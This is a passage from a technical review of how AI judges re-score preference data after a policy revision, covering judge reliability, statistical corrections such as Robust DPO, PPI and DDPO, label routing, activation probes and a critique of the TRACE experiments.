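Much of the gap between 60% and 75% probably comes from disagreement among people. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a judge that always picks it agrees with the majority but with only 60% of individuals. The same judge will therefore show lower agreement with single labels than with a panel's combined label.

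Larger differences in score predicted people's choices more reliably, while small differences predicted them only slightly better than chance. This supports treating a narrow win as a weak label. But Hitzig and colleagues tested criteria written for each prompt by people describing what they wanted. A revised policy is more general and may be meant to override what many users want.

### Judges tested under a changed policy

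No published study appears to compare AI re-scoring of preference pairs with fresh human labels after a developer's real policy revision. The closest evidence comes from content moderation. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50,000 social media posts about conflict between men and women. Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. Experts then wrote four exemptions, such as one for posts that only explain the law, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

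One method was to give Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, the policy without any labelled examples. Under the original policy, its precision averaged 49.8% across the four levels, so about half the posts it assigned to a level belonged there. Under the revised policy, the average fell to 45.9%, and its recall, the share of a level's posts that it found, was at most 55.3% for any level. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those recall figures, so it can't have been above 55.3%. Since the revision left 80% of the human labels unchanged, keeping all the old labels would have been much more accurate than relabelling every post with this model.

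That warning is based on one fairly small model on a difficult four-way task, and stronger judges may do much better. The experiment also differs from re-scoring because the revision was simulated and the items were single posts instead of preference pairs. Lu and colleagues did not report separate results for the posts whose labels changed.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested models on cases where the correct verdict changes with the policy, though for images. They showed models the same image under different written policies and gave credit for a pair of policies only if the model was right under both. A model that ignores the policy gets about half of these items right but has a paired score of 0. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, came close to that pattern, with 52.2% accuracy and a paired score of 3.2%. GPT-5.4 had 67.8% accuracy and a paired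 score of 45.5%.

GPT-5.4's paired score is about what its accuracy predicts, so it isn't evidence of a special weakness on changed verdicts. GPT-5.4 was right 67.8% of the time, and if its errors under the two policies were independent, it would be right under both about 46% of the time. The same calculation predicts a paired score of 27% for GuardReasoner, but it scored 3.2%, which does show that it failed to respond to the policy. People who took the test were right on 88% and 90% of items in its two halves. The correct answers came from applying fixed rules to image descriptions that three AI models had voted on, so some of the human "errors" may be mistakes in those descriptions.

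A developer can use the same paired test in re-scoring. People identify some changed pairs, and the judge labels each one under both the old and the revised policy. A judge that picks the informative painkiller answer both times would look accurate if tested only under the revised policy, but the paired test would show that it was following its own preference.

A judge that does well under one policy may not do well under the next. When Weng and colleagues repeated their rewording tests with a second policy, the judges' ranking by sensitivity changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to equivalent rewordings of the first policy and the most sensitive to rewordings of the second. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a company's moderation system in which each combination of model and prompt must pass a test on examples labelled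 by policy experts before it is used. The company repeats the test on new examples to detect changes in the policy, the content or the model.

### When several verdicts agree

People can't label every pair, so a developer needs some sign of which AI labels to trust, and one possible sign is agreement among all the judges. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 choose the better of two grammar corrections. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which all three models had agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one.

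At least three of the four people agreed on which correction was better for 31 of the pairs where the AI judges were unanimous and 19 of the pairs where they were split. The AI label matched this human consensus in 24 of the 31 unanimous cases (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 split cases (57.9%), but the samples are so small that the gap could easily be due to chance. Unanimity helped only a little on a larger set of existing human judgments, where unanimous labels were right 83.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a simple majority and 80.5% for the best single judge.

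The stronger finding is that people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and only 38% of the pairs where the judges split. A split vote often marks a pair that people also find hard, and one more human label won't settle such a pair. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that graded whether answers inappropriately agreed with users. The model mostly disagreed with the human majority on examples where the people also disagreed with each other.

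Agreement between repeated runs of one judge is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with human labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three versions of one judge's prompt produced the same label for 75.1% of responses. The final automated labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%).

Glass and Miron found that agreement with human labels rose from 83.3% after one run to 92.0% when they kept only examples where all five runs gave the same verdict. They attribute the increase to removing unstable examples, not to better labels. When only one of the five runs marked an example as noncompliant, the human label matched that run rather than the other four 55.3% of the time.

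A rule that keeps only unanimous labels will remove many changed pairs if a conflict between the judges' training and the revised policy splits the vote. The remaining labels will look more accurate partly because a larger share of them belong to unchanged pairs. And if all the judges learned the same old norm, they may unanimously keep an outdated label. The developer should therefore have people check some unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones, and count how many changed pairs remain after filtering.

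### Equal scores for different reasons

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still reward different features of an answer. Hou and colleagues, in their study of scientific answers, also measured how citations related to the choices of people and four AI judges. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of an answer's sources raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. A similar increase in the total number of citations lowered that chance by 3.5 points with people and 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen.

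In a second dataset of 169 pairs, people penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. The AI judges showed no comparable penalty. Only the people could open the cited sources, which may explain part of the difference. These estimates are correlations, so they don't prove that the citations caused the choices.

Hou and colleagues warn that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can obscure such quirks. Suppose the revised medical rule also required references. A judge that failed to detect mismatched references would pass some answers that break the rule. If those answers were rare, the judge's overall agreement with people would barely fall, but a model trained on its labels could learn that anything resembling a reference is good enough.

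A developer can test for this by damaging the references in some answers and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. When Hou and colleagues changed publication years or shuffled the words in titles, all four judges became less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. But wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, whereas a person checking the references would object more to a future date because it is obviously impossible.

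## Correcting judge errors with a small set of human labels

A developer who has fresh human labels for a few hundred old pairs can use them both to test the AI judge and to help correct its mistakes across the whole re-scored dataset. Which correction works depends on whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge mislabels a fraction $e$ of pairs and every pair runs the same risk. If people prefer response A with probability $p$, the judge's label favours A with probability

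$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 0.9 appears in the labels as 0.74. DPO would then learn a score gap of about 1.05 instead of 2.20, so a clear preference would be learned as a weak one.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss to remove this bias. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\ell'$ is the loss with the label reversed, their loss is

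$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell'}{1-2e}$$

For $e = 0.2$ this is $1.33\,\ell - 0.33\,\ell'$. The label is right 80% of the time, so the wrong order gets an average weight of $0.8 \times (-0.33) + 0.2 \times 1.33 = 0$. The right order gets an average weight of 1, as it would with perfect labels. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds $\ell'$ with weight $e$ instead of subtracting it. That makes the model less confident but increases the bias, and in this example the model would learn a preference of 0.64.

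For the same theoretical guarantee, Robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where $e$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 2.8 times as many at $e = 0.2$ and 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels at random. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and label smoothing reached 0.83. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses Robust DPO as one of its training losses.

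A single error rate poorly describes a judge applying a revised written policy. The judge in the earlier example was right on 95% of the 9,200 unchanged pairs and 60% of the 800 changed pairs, for an overall error rate of 7.8%. On the changed pairs, uncorrected DPO puts 40% of the training weight on the wrong order. Robust DPO with $e = 0.078$ lowers that share only to 38%. Estimating a separate rate for the 2,000 pairs on the rule's subject, where the judge is wrong 19% of the time, lowers it to 34%. If the judge were wrong on most of the changed pairs, extra data would only reinforce the old rule in the model.

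Some noise models let the error rate vary with the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labellers who compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger, with more mistakes when the two are similar in strength. Applied to single pairs, the same idea would put most errors where the two responses are close in quality. This assumption is wrong after a policy edit, because a judge can mislabel the painkiller pair even though the refusal and the informative answer are far apart in quality under either rule. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, training a network to estimate each pair's chance of a flipped label from its content. But without some labels made under the revised policy, the network would have trouble distinguishing a judge's mistake from an unusual rule.

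### Measuring the judge's bias on a sample

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of the judge's labels. The judge labels every pair, people label a random subset, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from its average over all pairs. The method makes no assumption about which pairs the judge gets wrong. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents it as an alternative to building a better judge.

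The simplest use is to estimate a share, such as the proportion of pairs that the revision changed. Let $\hat z$ be 1 if the judge reverses a pair and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be the same for a person. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that both have labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat z_j - z_j)$$

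The judge in the example reverses 9.4% of the 10,000 pairs. Suppose people label 500 pairs at random. On average, the judge reverses 47 of these and people reverse 40, so the judge's share is 1.4 points too high. Subtracting that gives 8.0%, the true share. But this corrects only the overall share. Of the judge's 47 reversals, 23 are wrong, and it misses 16 pairs that should be reversed. The developer still doesn't know which of the remaining 9,500 labels are wrong.

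The judge also adds limited information here. With the 500 human labels alone, the 95% margin on the share is about 2.4 points. Adding the judge with the formula above widens it slightly, to 2.5 points. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the error. The best value here is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 2.1 points. About 665 human labels would give the same margin without a judge.

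Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these estimators on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They kept the human votes for a random 10% of comparisons, fewer than 50 in each case, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, 90% intervals based on the judge's labels alone never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

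But those intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. The human votes alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide, so judges this weak added no useful precision. An older correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, adjusts the judge's results using its estimated rates of the two kinds of error, and its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples this estimator is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect.

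### Correcting the training loss

Training minimises an average too, namely the average loss over the pairs, so a developer can correct that average in the same way. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call the resulting method Debiased DPO, or DDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell_j(\hat z_j) - \ell_j(z_j)\big]$$

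Here $\ell_i(\hat z_i)$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ with the judge's label, and $\ell_j(z_j)$ is the loss on pair $j$ with the human label. The weight $w_j$ corrects for human-labelled responses that came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. It is the probability of the two responses in pair $j$ under the source of the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the source of the human-labelled pairs. If people label a random sample of the old pairs, both sources are the same and every $w_j$ is 1.

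When the judge and the person agree on a sampled pair, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it simplifies to $d$, the trained model's score for the response the person chose minus its score for the other response. Training therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. With 500 human labels for 10,000 pairs, each mistake found in the sample counts about as much as 20 ordinary pairs, because it represents similar mistakes elsewhere. The correction applies whether those mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated on changed pairs, which is its main advantage over Robust DPO.

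The same term could lead a large model to memorise the judge's mistakes in the sample without learning the rule behind them. The loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, with no lower limit, and the sample in this example contains only about 39 mistakes, 16 of which are changed pairs that the judge missed. A sensible precaution would be to hold back some fresh human labels and stop training when the loss on them rises.

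The theoretical guarantee limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall below that of the best available model. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

Here, $v$ measures how flexible the class of models is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$ is the error in estimating the weights. The constant $c$ is a lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights. The proof also requires that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some model in the class can represent the correct reward. For a large language model, $v$ would be enormous, so the bound is more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for predicting its size.

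With a better judge, fewer human labels give the same precision, because $n$ appears only in the ratio $\nu/n$. But Xia and colleagues define $\nu$ as a disagreement rate given the prompt and the two responses, so it must be low for each pair, not just on average. In the running example, the rate averages 7.8% but is 40% on changed pairs. The correction is still unbiased on those pairs, but it is least precise there.

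In the main experiments, the researchers imitated a faulty judge by reversing 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. A further experiment used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the judge and a much larger one, Qwen3-30B, in place of human labelers. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The win rates in the table are comparable only within a row because the opponents and evaluators differ between rows.

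| Task and source of errors | DPO on mixed labels (%) | DDPO (%) | DPO on all correct labels (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random reversals | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77 |
| Summaries, random reversals | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90 |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92 |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60 |

The correction closed less of the gap in the last row, which is the most relevant to re-scoring because its errors come from an actual judge. Xia and colleagues did not include Robust DPO in the comparison, even though it handles random reversals. They also didn't train on the human-labelled 20% alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels added.

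Their second method, DIPO, does not use the Bradley-Terry model and has a stronger guarantee. But it generates new responses throughout training, so it is not a re-scoring method.

### Choosing which pairs people label

A developer can use new human labels to replace the judge's labels on particular pairs, or to measure the judge's errors and correct for them in the remaining pairs. Replacement is most useful for pairs the judge probably got wrong. Measurement requires a random sample, or at least a known probability of selecting each pair. If people labelled only pairs on which several judges disagreed, and the developer treated these as a random sample, the developer would greatly overestimate the error rate on the other pairs.

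A developer can combine the two uses by weighting. In the targeted plan described earlier, people label 250 of the 940 reversals and 250 of the 1,460 pairs on the rule's subject that the judge kept. Each sampled reversal counts as 3.8 pairs, and each sampled kept pair counts as 5.8. If the subject filter catches every changed pair, this targeting reduces the margin of error on the share of changed pairs much more than a better estimator does, to about 1 point compared with 2.1 points for PPI++ with 500 random labels.

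Rules with serious consequences justify more human labeling. If only 60 pairs involve possible emergencies, like the chest pain pair, people can label all 60, and the developer needs no statistical correction for them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts labels in the judge's prompt as examples. Labels used this way can't also measure the judge's errors, because the prompt already contains the answers.

*RLTHF*, the project that relabelled HH-RLHF and TL;DR, gives the most detailed evidence on routing pairs between people and an AI judge. The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported each label. They automatically reversed the lowest-ranked labels, which the scores strongly contradicted, and had people label the pairs just above those. For the next round, they trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated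 four times, and on the AI labels with the strongest support.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly placed one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. In a separate test on HH-RLHF with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method, which repeats the human labels and removes doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7% after five rounds. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels brought accuracy to only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels, because the AI labels outnumbered the human ones.

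These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the human labels came from the altered sets described earlier, in which a reward model had reversed 25% of the labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR.

The automatic reversals are also risky after a policy edit, because a reward model learns whichever pattern is more common. If the judge correctly reverses most of the medical refusals, the remaining outdated labels will look like mistakes, and reversing them will help. But if the judge corrects only a minority, the corrected pairs will look like the mistakes, and the procedure will restore the old rule. Checking a few dozen pairs on the rule's subject by hand before any automatic reversal would show which case applies.

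### Spreading labels with a model's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, described earlier, predict a judge's preference from its activations. A similar probe, trained on a few human labels, can label a large dataset. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, ran up to 500 labelled pairs through a language model and recorded its middle-layer activations at the end of each response. They trained a linear probe on these activations to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. They then used the probe to label about 50,000 other pairs, marking the higher-scoring response in each as chosen.

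The probe's labels were right on 58% to 62% of HH-RLHF pairs, 60% to 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 75% to 79% of pairs from Nectar, another public dataset. The smallest models did no better than chance as judges on any of the three datasets. Larger models were often better than the probes. Qwen 3 14B judged 89.9% of Nectar pairs correctly, though it too was at chance on HH-RLHF. A probe is therefore probably the weaker option when a capable judge can follow the revision.

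The method can produce better results than training directly on a small set of human labels. On HH-RLHF, according to an AI evaluator, DPO with the 50,000 probe labels beat DPO with the original 500 labels for four of five models, though by less than half a point for one of the four. It also beat DPO with 1,000 original labels for four models, but lost to DPO with 2,500 for all five. A developer who can collect a few thousand new human labels may do better to train on them directly.

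In a small evaluation, four people compared models trained on probe labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels or on random ones. The models were trained with either DPO or IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair instead of widening it indefinitely.

| Model and method | Against original labels: won / lost (%) | Against random labels: won / lost (%) |
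|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, DPO | 21.7 / 60.9 | 42.0 / 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 20.9 / 65.1 | 28.1 / 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IPO | 76.2 / 19.0 | 52.6 / 26.3 |

With 250 response pairs spread over six comparisons, each result has a wide margin of error. Under DPO, the probe labels were clearly worse than the originals, and for Llama they were no better than random labels. For IPO, the AI evaluator reached the opposite conclusion from the human evaluation. In its judgments, the model with probe labels lost 44.8% to 34.4% against the original labels and 53.8% to 28.2% against the random ones. Galatolo and Beloucif describe the human and automated results as agreeing in direction, which is true for DPO but not for IPO.

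Their analysis of PRISM is more encouraging for re-scoring under a changed standard. When they grouped its pairs by the labellers' location and age, the activations of a pretrained model separated chosen from rejected responses, but much of that separation disappeared in the version trained to follow common preferences. If a revised rule goes against a judge's training, a probe on the pretrained model might work better than one on the judge. The 500 labels should all be on pairs about the rule's subject, because a probe trained on a random 500 would mostly learn what makes an email or a summary good.

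### What the human labels must match

All of these methods need human labels made under the revised written policy, and a developer who has just edited a rule has none. Using the old labels instead would be worse than doing nothing. DDPO would count every correct reversal of an old label as a judge error, and its corrected loss would equal, on average, the loss on the original dataset, so the developer would pay for re-scoring and then undo its effect. Labels made under a draft of the revised policy cause a milder version of the same problem if the wording changed afterwards.

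The labelled pairs also have to come from the pool being corrected. Recent conversations show how the current model behaves, which may differ from the responses in the pool. For example, if the current model rarely refuses medical questions, a sample of recent conversations will contain few refusals like the one in the painkiller pair, and those few will need very large weights to represent all the refusals in the pool. If the sample contains none, reweighting can't make up for their absence.

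Calculating the weights requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which is hard to recover for a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose responses came from 17 models. The weights in DDPO also adjust only for differences between responses, so the prompts must already be similar. Chen and colleagues leave differences between the labelled sample and the remaining data to future work. For re-scoring, the simplest solution is to draw the sample for human labelling from the old pairs.

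The people labelling that sample also need a NEITHER option. Robust DPO and DDPO both assume that one response in each pair is better, so they can't correct a both-violate pair that the judge has mistaken for an ordinary one. Prediction-powered inference can estimate how many such pairs remain, using the same formula with $z = 1$ for a both-violate pair. If the estimate is high, the developer has to improve the compliance check before correcting the preferences.

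## Training on re-scored pairs: the TRACE experiments

Even after measuring and correcting an AI judge's labels, a developer may not know whether training on them produces a model that follows the revised written policy. So far, only Sen Sharma and colleagues have tested this after a policy change. They posted the first version of their TRACE study in 2025 and a revised version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The two versions differ on several points that affect how to interpret the results.

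### A separate loss for each group

TRACE starts with a model trained under the old written policy and keeps a frozen copy as the reference model. The judge's verdicts divide the old pairs into reversals, both-violate pairs and retained pairs, and each group has its own loss. In the formulas, $y_w$ is the old chosen response and $y_l$ the old rejected one. The DPO score $s_\theta$, defined earlier, compares a response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model. For a reversal, the loss is

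$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

This is ordinary DPO with the two responses swapped. Sen Sharma and colleagues call it IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the scores. But the formula in their algorithm is DPO's, so the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap.

On the painkiller pair, this loss favours the informative answer over the refusal. But the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it also falls if both answers lose probability and the refusal loses more. *C2-DPO* describes this as typical of DPO in practice, and proves that both responses tend to lose probability under a closely related objective. In experiments across several tasks, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that higher-quality chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones.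 This matters for reversals because they promote a response that previously lost. The informative painkiller answer lost only because of the old rule, but a reversal would also promote a compliant answer that lost because it was badly written.

For both-violate pairs, TRACE borrows a loss from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), a method for making a model unlearn something. It treats an unwanted response as the rejected half of a DPO pair that has no chosen half. TRACE applies it to both responses:

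$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = -\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

An older approach maximises the loss on the unwanted text. It never eases the pressure to make that text less probable, and it can badly damage the model. Here, the pressure on a response is proportional to $\sigma(s_\theta)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training. With the released setting of $\beta = 0.3$, it falls to about 0.12 once the response has become roughly 800 times less probable.

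On the chest pain pair, this makes both the refusal and the advice to sleep it off less likely, but gives no hint of what the model should write instead. TRACE can therefore have a language model write a compliant answer $y_c$, and replace the suppression loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c)-s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The old rejected response doesn't appear in this formula. Training would favour an instruction to call for emergency help over the refusal, and would do nothing directly about the advice to sleep it off.

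For a retained pair, TRACE applies a penalty for drifting from the old model, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the reference model's predictions and the new model's on the old chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions match and grows as they separate. The full objective adds the three parts together:

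$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{conflicts}} w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i + \alpha\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{retained}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain},j}$$

The conflicts are the reversals and the both-violate pairs, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for the pair's group, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 in the released settings.

### Weighting conflicts by their gradients

The weight $w_i$ depends on whether training on pair $i$ would also help with a small batch of pairs that stands for the behaviour the developer wants. A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair $i$'s loss and $g_{\text{target}}$ the gradient of the loss on the target batch, both computed at the starting model. A small training step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ changes the target loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{target}}, g_i\rangle$, where the brackets mean multiplying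 the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. TRACE sets

$$w_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\langle g_{\text{target}}, g_i\rangle\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\langle g_{\text{target}}, g_k\rangle\big)}$$

In a toy model with two parameters and a target gradient of (1, 2), pairs with gradients (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −2) have dot products with the target gradient of 5, 1 and −4. Their weights are 0.83, 0.17 and 0, so the third pair, which would increase the target loss, has no effect on training.

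The target batch has 100 pairs in the released settings. About a third are retained pairs in their old order, and another third are reversals in their new order. For the remaining pairs, TRACE takes prompts from both-violate pairs, matches each with a compliant answer drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, and marks that answer as better than the old chosen response. The new answer may be unrelated to the prompt, so the preferred answer to the question about chest pain could be an email to a landlord.

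Sen Sharma and colleagues call this a gold-standard batch, but it comes entirely from the judge's verdicts. Their slides describe the weighting as a way to reduce the influence of noisy conflicts. That is plausible for isolated mistakes, whose gradients point in unusual directions. But if the judge consistently misreads a clause, the misreading also shapes the target, and the weights will favour the pairs that share it.

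The weights in TRACE's printed algorithm sum to 1 over all conflicts, so with 5,000 conflicts the average weight would be 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for every retained pair. Followed literally, the algorithm would barely change the model. The results show that the models did change, so the released code presumably balances the terms differently, and anyone rebuilding TRACE from the algorithm should check the weighting.

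### Two datasets and two revisions

The experiments used the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The main dataset was a sample of 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Its old written policy lists 19 kinds of harm, including threats to national security and cruelty to animals, for judging whether a response is safe.

The revised policy sorts the same harms into four priority tiers. It adds exceptions for educational, historical, therapeutic, and legal or journalistic content, but these do not apply where human trafficking, physical harm or sexual exploitation is involved. Where relevant, the model should also acknowledge uncertainty, consider other cultures' perspectives, offer constructive alternatives and point to sources. On subjects in the top two tiers, the model must reason explicitly about ethical consequences in its response.

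This policy is hard to apply with a judge that can only answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". It ranks harms in tiers but doesn't specify whether a low-priority violation makes a response non-compliant. Many safe responses probably also fail the new requirements, because they weren't written with sources or cultural perspectives in mind.

For a cleaner test, Sen Sharma and colleagues built SynthValueBench. They took 30,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and for each one GPT-4o wrote a chosen response that followed a four-rule policy and a rejected response that broke it. In the revised policy, sharp criticism replaces the ban on personal attacks and the health rule is stricter, while the rules on financial crime and intellectual property are unchanged. The researchers used 20,000 prompts for training and 10,000 for testing, and manually reviewed 500 of the pairs.

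Every label in SynthValueBench follows from the old policy by design. Human labels also reflect taste, writing quality and mistakes, and re-scoring has to preserve the first two. The benchmark therefore tests TRACE's training step under favourable conditions and provides little evidence of how well sorting works on a dataset with human labels.

### The unlearning method that TRACE had to beat

The main baseline in the experiments was U2A (Unlearning to Align). In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) asked which bad responses a model should unlearn. They drew 150 random groups of 32 bad responses and made a Llama 2 model unlearn each group in turn. Unlearning some groups raised the model's average reward, while unlearning others lowered it. U2A therefore predicts the gain from unlearning each response, starts with the most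 useful ones and gives each a weight, which may be zero.

TRACE's weights come from this idea, but the two formulas differ in sign. Feng and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the gradient product because their target is a reward to maximise. The TRACE formula has no minus sign, which is correct only because its algorithm uses a loss to minimise. Using a reward in the TRACE formula would favour exactly the wrong pairs.

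U2A performed respectably in Feng and colleagues' own experiments. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1 8B, its best variant reached an average reward of 1.25, compared with −0.28 for DPO. With Llama 2 7B, DPO did better, at −6.73 compared with −7.15 for U2A. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn what to write as well as what to unlearn. Adding good responses to the training improved U2A, and with as many as DPO had, it outperformed DPO.

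That makes the version of U2A in the TRACE experiments a weak baseline. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe it as purely punitive. On the painkiller pair, such a method learns to avoid the refusal but never trains on the informative answer. A U2A model that also trained on the compliant response in each reversal would have been a fairer test of whether TRACE's design adds anything.

### What human raters preferred

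People compared responses from TRACE, U2A and DPO-Gold, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that best followed the revised policy. The researchers treat DPO-Gold, a model trained with DPO on a fully relabelled dataset, as the upper limit.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, raters preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of cases and DPO-Gold to U2A in 87.1%. On SynthValueBench, the rates were 85.3% and 92.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.76 and 0.80, so the raters mostly agreed. In the first version of the paper, Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that raters preferred DPO-Gold to TRACE in 68.2% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF.

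These rates are not quite consistent. If raters picked one winner from each set of three and all the rates came from those picks, the two results against U2A would imply a 60% preference for DPO-Gold over TRACE. The 68.2% may come from a separate count. Either way, raters preferred DPO-Gold to TRACE in more than three in five choices, which is hard to reconcile with the first version's conclusion that TRACE nearly matches full retraining.

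The 81.8% is a win rate, but the project page wrongly presents it as the share of the gap between U2A and DPO-Gold that TRACE closes. TRACE does close 80% of that gap on the compliance scores discussed next, so the claim is about right for that measure.

The first version also describes the direction of the test inconsistently. Sen Sharma and colleagues write that they took a model trained on the new policy, applied TRACE with the old policy as the target, and checked whether this recovered the old model. Yet they also write that they asked raters which response best followed the new policy. If both descriptions were accurate, raters would have favored whichever method changed the model least. The 2026 materials drop the reversed description but report the same 81.8%, so the experiment itself presumably didn't change, and the most likely explanation is an error in the original write-up.

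### Two versions of DPO on judge labels

The other main result is the share of a model's responses that comply with the revised policy. Sen Sharma and colleagues compare TRACE with "Naive Oracle DPO", which trains on the judge's labels without TRACE's separate losses and weights.

| Model | Old pairs used | Naive Oracle DPO (%) | TRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 35.9 | 55.9 |
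| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20,000 | 52.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5,000 | 37.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10,000 | 48.2 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20,000 | 53.9 | 71.8 |

The lead is large at every size, between 17 and 20 points. TRACE with 5,000 pairs also beat plain DPO with 20,000, though by only half a point on Gemma. The researchers attribute the gains to the sorting and weighting rather than to access to a strong judge.

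DPO-Gold's score of 73.8%, reported in a separate table, is hard to explain. According to the repository, GPT-4o also made the "gold" labels, by checking every pair against the revised policy. If so, both models were trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels, yet their scores differ by about 20 points. Neither the repository's description nor the project page explains how the models differ.

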